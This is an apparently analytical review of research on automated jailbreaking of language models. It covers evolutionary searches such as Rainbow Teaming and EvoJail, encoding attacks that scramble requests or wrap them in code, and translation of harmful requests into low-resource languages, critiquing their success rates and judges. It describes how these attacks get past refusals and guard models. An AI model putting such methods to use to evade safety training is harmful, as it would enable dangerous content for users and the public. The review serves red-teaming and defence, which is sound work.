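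Coverage, the share of cells that contain a prompt, is also an imperfect measure. In Wang, Xue and colleagues' experiments, Rainbow Teaming filled only 40% to 66% of the grid, although the archives in its original paper were full. This may be partly because Rainbow Teaming files a prompt under the style it asked the rewriting model to produce, whereas Wang, Xue and colleagues have a judge decide which style the prompt has. A filled cell may also contain a failed attack. Dividing their total scores by the number of filled cells gives an average probability of an unsafe reply of about 0.69 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 on Gemma 2 9B.

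Mitra's scores are even weaker evidence of harm. Every prompt contained the same placeholder request for unspecified harmful content, so the experiment measured whether models refused, not what they would have disclosed. The judge looked for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 replies. The best score on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.8, which Mitra treats as compliance, although the description of the judge defines only scores of 0, 0.4 and 1.

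It is also doubtful whether Mitra's problem needed an evolutionary search. There are only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, so a budget of 900 queries could have tested each one 25 times. The full space is larger, because a candidate can also have a second strategy and a persona, but a simple grid would have given every combination the same number of attempts and made empty or low-scoring cells easier to interpret.

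Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.4, meaning an ambiguous reply, on every strategy. Mitra suggests that when a model redirects the user without plainly refusing, the search has no basis for choosing among candidates because they all score the same. This explanation is plausible, but a judge with so few possible scores may also have missed real differences between the replies.

None of these searches ran directly against a current leading model. Most targets were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not commercial products with guard classifiers.

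### What a second objective buys

Wang, Huang and colleagues wanted a relevance objective because an unsafe reply may have little to do with the question, and a search that rewards only harm could end up with such replies. Relevance alone would not be enough either, since a refusal that repeats the question may score well on it.

However, the 93% success rate on Llama 2 comes from a search for harm alone, so the comparison with AutoDAN doesn't show whether a second objective helps. In a separate comparison, the two-objective version matched or beat the single-objective one on each model, and did better in every scenario on two models that also accept images. This is slightly surprising, because adding a second objective usually worsens results on the first. The relevance objective may have steered the search away from off-topic replies that would not have counted as successes.

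Some targets make these results hard to interpret. GPT-2-XL, for example, had no safety training, so its harmful replies are not jailbreaks in the usual sense. The abstract lists stealth among the objectives, but the method section defines scores only for harm and relevance.

Another possible second objective is the number of queries. *Scaling the Strategy Wall* (Tao, Huang and Zheng, 2026) uses NSGA-II to find templates that succeed often and need few attempts, and reports success rates of up to 98.75% on models such as Llama 3. Fewer attempts would help an attacker escape notice, but the resulting Pareto front could also show a provider how much a stricter query limit would reduce an attacker's success.

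In quality-diversity searches, variety serves as the second objective, and Samvelyan and colleagues measured how enforcing it affects the success rate. Their program normally discards a new prompt if it is too similar to its parent. With this filter, the archive's success rate was 92%, and its score for overlapping wording was 0.42, where lower means more varied. Without the filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the overlap score rose to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts across many cells.

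The speciation studies are less conclusive. In Shelar and Desell's earlier experiment, dividing the population into species raised peak toxicity from 0.47 to 0.73 and increased the range of topics covered. The gain in toxicity was confined to a few extreme prompts, since the 95th percentile was about 0.3 with or without species. Toxicity is also a poor measure of harm, because dangerous instructions in a calm tone might score low, while a rude answer to a harmless question scores high.

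In their later study, Shelar and Desell instead used a moderation score for illicit content and doubled the number of runs. They combined two measures of similarity with two ways of grouping prompts into species. One measure compares embeddings, which represent each prompt's meaning as a vector, and the other uses a model to judge whether two prompts imply each other. The first grouping method places a prompt with the nearest leader, if one is close enough. The second links prompts into chains of neighbours, so two members of a species may have little in common.

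Linking neighbours gave the highest median scores, 0.80 with either measure, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 for grouping around leaders. But the 95% intervals for the differences both include zero (−0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.32 with implication), so ten runs were too few to establish which method is better. The top 50 prompts became less varied during the search in every version, including the one without species.

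The two versions that reached 0.80 produced very different populations. With embeddings, the 21 species whose best prompts scored above 0.9 covered 20 topics. With implication, nearly all the prompts that belonged to a species were in the same one. Another 70 prompts outside any species scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from the same starting prompt. Reporting only the best scores would make the two searches look equally useful.

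### Do varied attacks help defenders more?

A single working prompt shows that a model has a weakness, but training the model to refuse it may fix little more than that wording. For example, Yu and colleagues report that a hand-written template that worked on one version of ChatGPT failed on the next, but worked again after they added new text to the beginning.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on a varied collection of jailbreak prompts makes a model harder to jailbreak. They ran their search 15 times against Llama 2 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They paired the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs with safe refusals written by a larger model, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these pairs, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three runs. The prompts' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% as measured with GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as measured with Llama Guard.

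The model lost little general ability. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 41.2% to 40.5%. Training also helped against PAIR, an attack in which a language model refines its prompts over several attempts. PAIR's success rate on the JailbreakBench behaviours fell from 14% to zero. This is better evidence that the training helps against unfamiliar attacks than the results on the 300 test prompts, which came from the same search as the training prompts and had the same categories and styles.

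Samvelyan and colleagues ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, and after 2,000 iterations 39% of the prompts in its archive succeeded. This search could find remaining weaknesses that the 300 test prompts might miss, because those prompts had evolved against the old model. The 39% figure is therefore more relevant for a developer who expects attackers to adapt. It is still less than half the original 92%, and the researchers expect further rounds of searching and training to reduce it again.

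These results show that training on a varied set of attacks can help, but not that the variety caused the benefit. The experiment did not include a model trained on an equally large but less varied set, so 1,200 versions of a few strong prompts might have worked nearly as well. The searches without the similarity filter could supply such a set. A developer could fine-tune one copy of the model on 1,200 prompts from those searches and another on 1,200 from the filtered searches, then run the same new search against both.

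## EvoJail and what its experiments show

Hong and colleagues' EvoJail changes how a request is encoded, whereas most jailbreak searches change its wording and leave it readable. Mitra's search could choose from six encoding options, but EvoJail has a language model write new ones. Each is a pair of small computer programs, one that scrambles an English sentence and one that is meant to restore it.

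### The attacks it builds on

EvoJail begins with encodings and templates that researchers designed by hand. In *CodeChameleon*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggested that a safety-trained model first checks a request for harmful intent and then writes its answer. On this view, an attacker must disguise the request enough to pass the check while keeping it understandable to the model. Their method rearranges the request and presents the result as a programming task that includes a decoding function. If the rule sorts words by length, "the library opens at nine" becomes "at the nine opens library".

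The target model reads the function's code and predicts what it would return, without running it. When Lv and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Llama 2, the models restored the exact text in 0% to 14% of cases, but a GPT judge found that they kept the meaning in 86% to 97%. Leaving out the function reduced the success rate by 30.5% to 47%, so the models seem to use it.

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) also wrote requests as code for the model to complete, storing the text in one of three standard data structures. They tested eight models on 520 requests, with one attempt at each. The average success rate was 51% for the structure that looked most like ordinary text and 78% for the one that looked least like it. Some smaller models did not follow this pattern. On Llama 2 7B, the rate was 88% for the middle structure but 54% for the one least like ordinary text, because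 the model often misread the task. In a test on 50 requests, switching the programming language from Python to Go raised the success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%.

The third method, *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024), reverses the order of words or letters and needs one query per request. It succeeded on 79% of requests on average across eight models, and on 88% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Weaker models had trouble undoing the reversal. The simplest version worked on 98% of requests with GPT-4 Turbo but only 31% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

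An encoding that works well on one model may therefore be too hard for another to decode, so it makes sense to search for encodings separately for each model.

### How EvoJail searches

A candidate has four parts: a plain-language description of the idea, an encoder, a decoder and a template, the text that presents the encoded request to the target model. The search tries each candidate on ten harmful requests and scores it on two objectives. The first is the attack success rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model. The second is the perplexity of the target's replies according to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, with lower perplexity being better.

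DeepSeek-V3 also writes the candidates, starting from five known rearrangements and producing ten new ones. The original five overlap, since Hong and colleagues describe both Stack and Reverse as reversing the order of the words.

In each round, the program chooses parents either by taking the candidates with the highest success rates or by comparing candidates in pairs and preferring the one that dominates, with equal probability. DeepSeek-V3 then writes a variant of one parent (mutation) or combines two (crossover). It also receives a note on whether each parent did better or worse than its own parents, so it can guess which part of a design helped. Ordinary mutation doesn't use this information.

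The program tests each new candidate by encoding a sentence and decoding it again. If the result differs from the original, DeepSeek-V3 has up to ten attempts to repair the code. The program then adds a template, drawn at random from a pool based on those of CodeChameleon and CodeAttack. It selects which candidates to keep by non-dominated sorting, as in NSGA-II. After the last round, it lists the first front at the top of the output, ranked by success rate.

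The random choice of template makes the scores harder to interpret, because a good encoding may score badly when paired with an unsuitable template. The effect could be large, since the success rate on Claude 2 rose from 2% to 24% when Ren and colleagues changed only how their code explained the task.

The search uses a population of 10 and runs for 20 rounds. If each round adds ten candidates, a search tests about 210 in total and sends the target model 2,100 messages, at one reply per request. With repairs, DeepSeek-V3 could have to write code 2,310 times, but the target's provider would not see any of those calls.

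The decoding test may let through a candidate that is still irreversible after the repairs, as long as the decoder runs and returns something. Hong and colleagues allow this to keep the search from becoming too narrow. CodeChameleon's results give some support to their decision, since a target model that only reads the code may recover the meaning without the exact words. However, a candidate that passes the test may still confuse such a model.

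The model may answer a different question from the one the attacker asked. In one of the two sample replies that Hong and colleagues print, the model restates the request with the question's first word at the end and the real last word missing. It is unclear how many of the final candidates had this kind of fault.

### The results

The targets were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. Hong and colleagues made three groups of ten requests from GPTFuzzer's question set and three from JailbreakBench, then ran the search on each group with each model. This gives 18 test instances but only 60 different requests. Each JailbreakBench group has one request from every category in that benchmark, while the GPTFuzzer groups are the first 30 questions in order.

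EvoJail had a larger hypervolume (the area of objective space that a set of candidates dominates) than all six other methods in 15 of the 18 instances, including all 12 on the Llama models. CodeAttack beat it in three of the six instances on GPT-4.1 nano, once by only 0.003.

Hong and colleagues then pooled candidates from the searches and tried them on the remaining requests in each benchmark. In the table below, the rows for searched requests are averages of the six scores in the paper, and the other rows are taken directly from the paper.

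| Target model | Requests | EvoJail | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | searched | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | searched | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | searched | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | unseen, GPTFuzzer | 0.762 | 0.059 | 0.340 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2 7B | unseen, JailbreakBench | 0.709 | 0.058 | 0.202 | 0.054 |
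| Llama 3.1 8B | unseen, GPTFuzzer | 0.790 | 0.739 | 0.614 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | unseen, JailbreakBench | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | unseen, GPTFuzzer | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.616 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | unseen, JailbreakBench | 0.549 | 0.610 | 0.419 | 0.114 |

EvoJail's lead is largest on the oldest model and disappears on the newest. On GPT-4.1 nano, CodeAttack, which uses no search, did slightly better on average. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that CodeAttack still dominated EvoJail's results on the unseen GPTFuzzer questions, even after they added more strategies to the pool.

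It is hard to tell from the results tables how often the attacks worked, because both tables give hypervolume and the success rates appear only in plots. Hong and colleagues rescaled failure rate and perplexity to the range of values they observed. If the lowest observed failure rate were 20%, a candidate with that rate would count as never failing. A hypervolume of 0.67 therefore does not necessarily mean that the best candidate succeeded on at least 67% of requests. It normally would if both objectives ran from 0 to 1 without rescaling, because the dominated region cannot be wider than that candidate's success rate.

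The paper's description of its results is also confusing. It says that failed attacks have a success rate of nearly 1, apparently because the plots label the failure rate as the success rate. It also says that CodeAttack failed on Llama 3.1 8B, although the results table lists its success rate there as between 0.55 and 0.62. The description fits Llama 2 much better.

The tables don't show how much the scores varied between runs, and each instance has only ten requests, so some of the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The gap between EvoJail and CodeAttack on Llama 2 can't easily be due to chance, since it is at least 0.37 in all six instances, but CodeAttack may not have been working properly there.

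### Did the rival attacks get a fair test?

Hong and colleagues ran the rival methods at their default settings in *EasyJailbreak*, a framework that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built to make attacks easier to compare. Zhou and colleagues do not list CodeAttack or FlipAttack among its methods, so someone presumably had to add them.

Several results differ sharply from earlier ones on Llama 2 7B. Ren and colleagues reported success rates of 33%, 88% and 54% for CodeAttack's three data structures, but the attack hardly worked in Hong and colleagues' tests. CipherChat, which uses letter codes such as Morse, scored a hypervolume of zero. Its success rates in earlier tests on the same model were 61% (Zhou and colleagues), 16% (Lv and colleagues) and 0% (Ren and colleagues, who used a different version of the method).

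The opposite happened with the collection of attacks from *Jailbroken*. Zhou and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both measured its success rate on Llama 2 7B at about 6%. In EvoJail's experiments, its average hypervolume was 0.26, almost as high as CodeChameleon's, although CodeChameleon had succeeded on at least 80% of requests in both earlier papers.

Possible explanations include differences in requests, judges, system prompts and default settings. Hong and colleagues describe CodeAttack as failing on Llama 2, and both of the sample replies they print for it are refusals. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that CodeAttack succeeded but scored badly on perplexity because it asks for the answer inside code, to which GPT-2 XL may assign low probability.

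Converting an attack to a new framework can also weaken it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. A similar loss would be too small to explain a fall from 88%, or even 33%, to almost zero.

FlipAttack's poor results are less surprising. The same study rebuilt the attack and reached a 98% success rate on GPT-4o, but weaker models often cannot undo the reversal, so it was likely to do poorly on targets this small. EvoJail had an advantage because its designers had ruled out letter-level codes, which they expected small models to misread, and its search discarded encodings the target could not handle. The ranking might differ on models that can easily read all of these encodings.

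EvoJail also had about 2,100 attempts to adapt to each target and group of requests, while CodeAttack and FlipAttack used designs from 2024. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test for comparing models, avoids this problem by excluding any model used to create or tune an attack. That rule would exclude all three of EvoJail's targets. It makes sense for ranking models, but a developer looking for weaknesses in one model would want the attacks to adapt to it.

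The MLCommons benchmark also uses each attack's most successful configurations, whereas Hong and colleagues used the defaults. A fairer comparison would let CodeAttack use 2,100 queries to try different data structures and programming languages. Another useful test would have DeepSeek-V3 write 210 encodings independently, with no selection or feedback. Without this test, we cannot tell how much the evolutionary search contributes beyond DeepSeek-V3's ability to write many encodings.

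### Many attempts at each request

To score EvoJail on unseen requests, Hong and colleagues tested a pool of strategies and counted only the one that worked best for each request. If several worked equally well, they counted the one with the most fluent reply. They applied the same rule to the rival methods. But EvoJail's pools had up to 16 strategies, while the original papers describe only four encodings for CodeChameleon and three data structures for CodeAttack.

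EvoJail's success rate kept rising as the pool grew from 3 strategies to 16, and the researchers concluded that the strategies were varied and complementary. But under this selection rule, adding a strategy can never lower the success rate.

Repetition alone has a similar effect. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each unaltered harmful request. They counted at least one success for every request when they matched keywords, but for only 50% of requests when they used a model as the judge. They also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, and they recommend giving every attack the same number of replies.

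The judge's mistakes also accumulate over many attempts. Zhou and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 400 replies. The most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo, classified as jailbreaks 7.35% of the replies that people had not. If a judge made that mistake independently each time, 16 failed attempts would produce at least one false success on about 70% of requests. Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge may make the same mistake on similar replies. DeepSeek-V3's error rate may also be higher or lower. But an attack with 16 attempts has more chances to be wrongly counted as a success than one with three or four.

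The pool size greatly affected the comparison. On Llama 2, EvoJail needed at least 14 strategies to dominate the attacks from *Jailbroken*. On the JailbreakBench requests with Llama 3.1 8B, four were enough to dominate CodeChameleon. An attacker can try 16 encodings in a row, so the pooled score is relevant to a provider that doesn't limit repeated attempts. It is weaker evidence of whether any one of EvoJail's encodings is better than those people had already designed.

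### Fluency is not stealth

Hong and colleagues treat low perplexity in the replies as a sign of output quality. This is reasonable up to a point, because gibberish is useless to an attacker, but refusals and irrelevant replies are fluent too, so low perplexity doesn't show that a jailbreak worked.

This may distort the trade-off the search is meant to map. Suppose refusals have a perplexity of 5 and harmful answers a perplexity of 15. If the search averages perplexity over all replies, a candidate that succeeds on one request in ten gets 6, and one that succeeds on eight in ten gets 13. The first looks more fluent only because the model refused it more often. Neither dominates the other, so both can stay on the Pareto front.

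Hong and colleagues report a clear conflict between success and fluency, and this effect could explain some of it. The search could avoid the problem by averaging perplexity over successful replies only. A candidate that was always refused would then get no fluency score.

Stealth depends on whether a defence detects the attack, and a filter on incoming messages checks only the prompt. AutoDAN's fluent prompts got past a filter that blocked high-perplexity text. EvoJail's prompts contain scrambled sentences and code, which such a filter might well block. The perplexity of the reply doesn't indicate whether it would.

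Liu and colleagues use perplexity in the opposite sense in their work on FlipAttack. They call a prompt stealthy if it has high perplexity for guard models, on the theory that the guards then fail to understand it. Their reversed requests averaged a perplexity of 810, compared with 50 for the originals. They also measured 12 for Morse code and 10 for Base64, and concluded from these low figures that guards can easily detect the codes. But Morse uses so few symbols that the next one is easy to predict, so it may have low perplexity even for a model that doesn't understand it.

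Running the prompts through guard models measures stealth more directly. Liu and colleagues did this with five guard models, and on average 98% of FlipAttack's prompts got through. Hong and colleagues report no such test for EvoJail, so we can learn little from their experiments about how it would do against a model with separate safeguards.

### What the successful replies contain

The two sample replies in EvoJail, both from Llama 2, are not very informative. One answers a question about throwing a friend's phone in a river and blaming someone else. It lists five steps: identify the objective, gather information, develop a plan, carry it out and evaluate the outcome. Much of this is generic planning advice. The reply mentions manipulating evidence as a possibility but doesn't explain how.

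The other request asks how to bully someone online. The reply has a similar structure and drifts towards tricking the victim into revealing private information, which the request did not ask for. Hong and colleagues see it as a strength that EvoJail's replies keep the malicious goal while avoiding explicit harmful content. Under a stricter standard, such as the marking scheme that Cunningham and colleagues used, such vague plans might not count as successes.

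They do show that the model failed to refuse. For comparison, under the CodeChameleon attack the model answered the bullying request with advice on preventing bullying, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Under the *Jailbroken* attack, it enthusiastically agreed to help but never identified the request. A judge that rewarded willingness instead of useful content would count that reply as a success, which might explain why *Jailbroken* scored better here than in earlier papers.

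DeepSeek-V3 both guides the search and grades the results, as Llama Guard 3 did for Wang, Xue and colleagues. If it scores confident five-step plans too highly, the search will find encodings and templates that produce more of them, and the tests on unseen requests won't reveal the problem.

Hong and colleagues could have used a judge with a known error rate. Zhou and colleagues' framework already included GPT-4 Turbo, which agreed with people on 93.5% of replies, and a faster classifier that agreed on 90.5%. Ren and colleagues reported 95% agreement between their judge and people. Regrading a sample of EvoJail's replies with people or a second model would show whether it still leads. Regrading could change the scores a lot. Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 96.0% for attacks using low-resource languages when they matched keywords, and 2.7% when they used a model judge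 with stricter scoring instructions.

### Languages, novelty and newer models

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues give low-resource languages as one of two examples of long-tail input, but none of their experiments uses one. The requests are in English and the starting encodings only rearrange words, so the experiments cover a narrow family of word-rearrangement puzzles, mostly wrapped in code. They provide no evidence about languages such as Zulu or Hausa, and very little about letter codes, which appear only in the rival methods.

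The experiments could easily have included a translation attack for comparison, because Zhou and colleagues' framework has one. In their tests, the translation attack succeeded on 2% of requests with Llama 2 7B and 63% with GPT-4, while CodeChameleon succeeded on 80% and 72%. Translated and encoded requests can evidently have very different effects on the same model, so results for one don't reliably predict results for the other.

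The paper also describes EvoJail as the first automated framework to use multi-objective evolutionary search for long-tail attacks. This may be true of the exact combination, but both parts had appeared in earlier work that Hong and colleagues don't cite. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had built EvoSynth, which evolves attacks in the form of code and can correct its own programs. BlackDAN, by Wang and colleagues, had applied multi-objective evolutionary search to jailbreaks in 2024.

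The choice of target models is a more serious limit. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the other two models were small even when they came out. A more capable model could decode a wider range of text, which would give the search more options, but it might also be better at recognising a harmful request after decoding it. Liu and colleagues' tests of FlipAttack provide evidence for both effects. Asking the model to decode the request step by step raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 17 points, but lowered it almost to zero on GPT-4o mini, apparently because the model then recognised the request.

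A later paper, *DARWIN* (2026), reports success rates of over 90% on GPT-5.5 and nearly 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a system that keeps inventing, combining and refining jailbreak strategies. This makes it less likely that EvoJail's evolving attacks work only on weak models. But DARWIN searches over jailbreak strategies in general, so its results don't show whether rearranging words would still work on models this large.

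### What a developer could learn from EvoJail

The main practical finding is that the fixed attacks performed unevenly across models. With the same judge and the same requests, CodeAttack averaged 0.05 on Llama 2 and 0.64 on GPT-4.1 nano. Even if a faulty setup explains the 0.05, a developer who ran only that version would have concluded that Llama 2 resisted this kind of encoding. EvoJail's lowest score in any of the 18 instances was 0.42. It found attacks that the judge accepted on every model, without anyone having to know in advance which encoding would work.

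The strategies also worked on requests that the search had not used, including 70 of the 100 in JailbreakBench. The pooled scores probably exaggerate how well the strategies did, but it seems unlikely that the encodings worked only on the ten requests they evolved on. Training a model to refuse those ten encoded requests would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. The developer would need to train on many different requests in these encodings, including harmless ones so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every word puzzle.

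A small team could also run a search of this size, since 2,100 short exchanges with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters need little computing power. Checking the results would take more effort, but one person could read and label all 100 replies, ten for each of the final ten candidates, in an afternoon to find out how many of the reported successes contain anything harmful.

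## How far low-resource languages weaken refusals in commercial models

EvoJail's experiments were all in English, so the evidence on low-resource languages comes from other research. Most of it tests chat models on machine translations of harmful English requests. In 2023, this method got past GPT-4's refusals on a large share of requests. Three 2026 studies of newer models had conflicting results. One found that translation alone rarely works, another found that some models are less safe in English, and a third found high failure rates across dozens of languages.

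### Where the 79% figure comes from

Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages with Google Translate and labelled GPT-4's replies by hand. The model engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, the four low-resource languages tested.

Later papers usually quote this experiment's combined figure of 79%, which counts a request as a success if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one of the four languages. The average for a single low-resource language was 35%. If the four attempts had been independent, the individual languages' rates would have given a combined figure of 84%.

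Yong and colleagues also pooled four mid-resource languages, which gave 22%, and four high-resource ones, which gave 11%, so low-resource languages were clearly the weak point on either count. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test in which a model gave unsafe replies to none of 75 requests in English and to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in five other languages. The paper contrasts this with the 79% for pooled low-resource languages and describes the difference as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But 79% is a poor baseline for judging whether models have improved, because 9.3% is an average over single languages. The closer comparison is 35%, though that figure comes from a different model and different requests.

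Many of GPT-4's harmful replies made sense when translated back into English, but they were often less useful than the more detailed instructions Yong and colleagues saw from a well-known English jailbreak prompt. In low-resource languages, GPT-4 sometimes took a request for a computer script as one for a theatre play, or explained what a virus was instead of how to spread one.

### Separating harmful replies from irrelevant ones

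Also in 2023, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests with versions in nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Their paper, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In tests where the user added malicious instructions to the requests, the rates of unsafe output were much higher, at 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4.

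Neither of these projects settled what to do with replies that were neither harmful nor refusals. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, used two measures instead of one:

harmful rate = harmful replies / (harmful replies + refusals)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant replies / all replies

In tests on nine high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was between 0% and 2% and its following rate was at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, its harmful rate ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and its following rate ranged from 65% to 82%. GPT-4 was therefore worse at both refusing and understanding what the user wanted in the low-resource languages.

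The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, so the 38% in Igbo is about 27% of all replies. Excluding them makes a larger difference in the data from Yong and colleagues, who counted successes as a share of all replies. The last column below recalculates their results using Shen and colleagues' method.

| Language | Engaged, as a share of all replies | Unclear replies | Engaged, as a share of clear replies |
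|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 66% | 47% |

Hmong moves from third place to first when only the requests GPT-4 understood well enough to respond to are counted, because it rarely refused them. A later model that understood Hmong better but had learned no more about refusing requests in it would therefore be more dangerous.

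Shen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B on safety data that they had translated into all the languages involved. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies about equally often in high- and low-resource languages (77% and 80%). Fine-tuning reduced the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages but only 10 points in low-resource ones. Meta's chat version of the model showed a similar pattern, with a fall of more than 40 points in high-resource languages and 23 in low-resource ones. The researchers concluded that pretraining was the limiting factor, because the model had seen too little text in low-resource languages to benefit much from the safety examples. They tested only one small model, and poor machine translation of the training data could have contributed to the result.

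### Single messages and longer conversations

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. To control translation quality, they translated each request back into English and scored its similarity to the original in three ways. They kept only the requests that scored at least one standard deviation above the average on all three, which left 47 of the MultiJail requests.

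Most of these requests failed when sent as single messages. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model to give harmful replies to more than 10% of them, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). Marx and Dunaiski compare these rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili, and conclude that newer safeguards have made simple translation much less effective. The true improvement may be smaller, because the older figure probably comes from a harder test in which the user added malicious instructions. It is close to the 80.92% that ChatGPT reached in that test.

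The choice of language had no statistically significant effect on whether a reply was harmful (p = 0.089), but the experiment had few requests and very few successes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. English had the lowest rate of harmful replies on every model.

Longer conversations were far more effective. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection in which people had jailbroken a model over several turns. They translated the user's messages and sent them one at a time, without adapting them to the replies. The success rate in English ranged from 52.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% on GPT-4o mini. These rates are high partly because every conversation had worked before in English. Success rates were nearly as high in Afrikaans but lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models gave more irrelevant or nonsensical replies.

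Native speakers then corrected the opening message of each conversation and continued it themselves, changing their approach as the model responded.

| Language | Translated messages, sent automatically | Native speakers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% | +15 |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% | +20 |
| Kiswahili | 62% | 63% | +1 |
| isiZulu | 49% | 62% | +13 |
| isiXhosa | 46% | 58% | +12 |

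In Marx and Dunaiski's results, the success rate rose by more in the English conversations, which needed no translation, than in isiZulu or isiXhosa. This counts against their conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. People may simply be better than a fixed script at steering a conversation. Their skill also varied, with one isiZulu speaker succeeding 29% of the time and another 79%.

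The overall increase, from 59.8% to 75.8%, overstates the difference too. The 59.8% figure weights all languages equally, but the 75.8% figure gives extra weight to Afrikaans, which had the most conversations. With equal weights, the native speakers' average would be 72.1%. They also tested only three of the seven models, not including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant.

Poor translation may still explain part of the gap between languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with replies labelled by people for comprehension as well as harm. On most models, attacks succeeded more often in these languages than in English. In Yoruba, the main obstacle was that the models did not understand the requests, so some replies looked safe only because the model had failed to engage.

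### Models that are less safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments to name its models. They sent all 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages to 16 models from the same five developers. They tested most models at four sampling settings, which control how random the replies are, giving 61 configurations. They collected ten replies to each request in each language and configuration, about 1.9 million in total.

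The overall jailbreak rate ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration (Claude 3 Haiku or Claude Haiku 4.5) to 28.1% for one Grok 4.1 Fast configuration. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model failed more often in English than in any other language: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations, and two of the five Claude configurations.

The count of 22 out of 61 overstates the evidence because different settings of one model are not independent. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was still the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

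The pattern was strongest in Grok. Averaged over all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions did so for 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

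Grok may have seemed safer in Bengali or Javanese because it did not understand the requests. To check, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of misunderstanding in Grok's replies, such as asking the user to translate the question. It found them in about 4% of Javanese replies and less than 1% of Bengali replies. Excluding these replies changed each language's rate by less than one point. This check would not catch a model that misunderstood a request and refused it anyway, but the researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and replies from the affected configurations. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

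GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. The amount of text available in each language does not easily explain the difference between developers, since all of them face the same shortage of Javanese text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and safety, but do not explain the mechanism.

They also repeated the test on XSafety, a different set of requests that its creators had translated with Google Translate. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations dropped out of the group and eight GPT configurations joined it. The reversal therefore extends beyond MultiJail and Grok, though the choice of requests partly determines which models show it.

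### Separating the model, the request and the language

A high jailbreak rate in Swahili might mean that the model is weak in general, that it is weak in Swahili, or that a few of the Swahili requests are unusually hard to refuse. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. They treated the models as students and safe replies as correct answers.

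For request i, model j and language L, the probability of a safe reply is:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the number is zero, which happens when the model's ability exactly matches the difficulty it faces. The other terms are:

- θⱼ, the model's general ability to respond safely, with English as the reference
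- δⱼL, how much better or worse this particular model is in language L
- βᵢ, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
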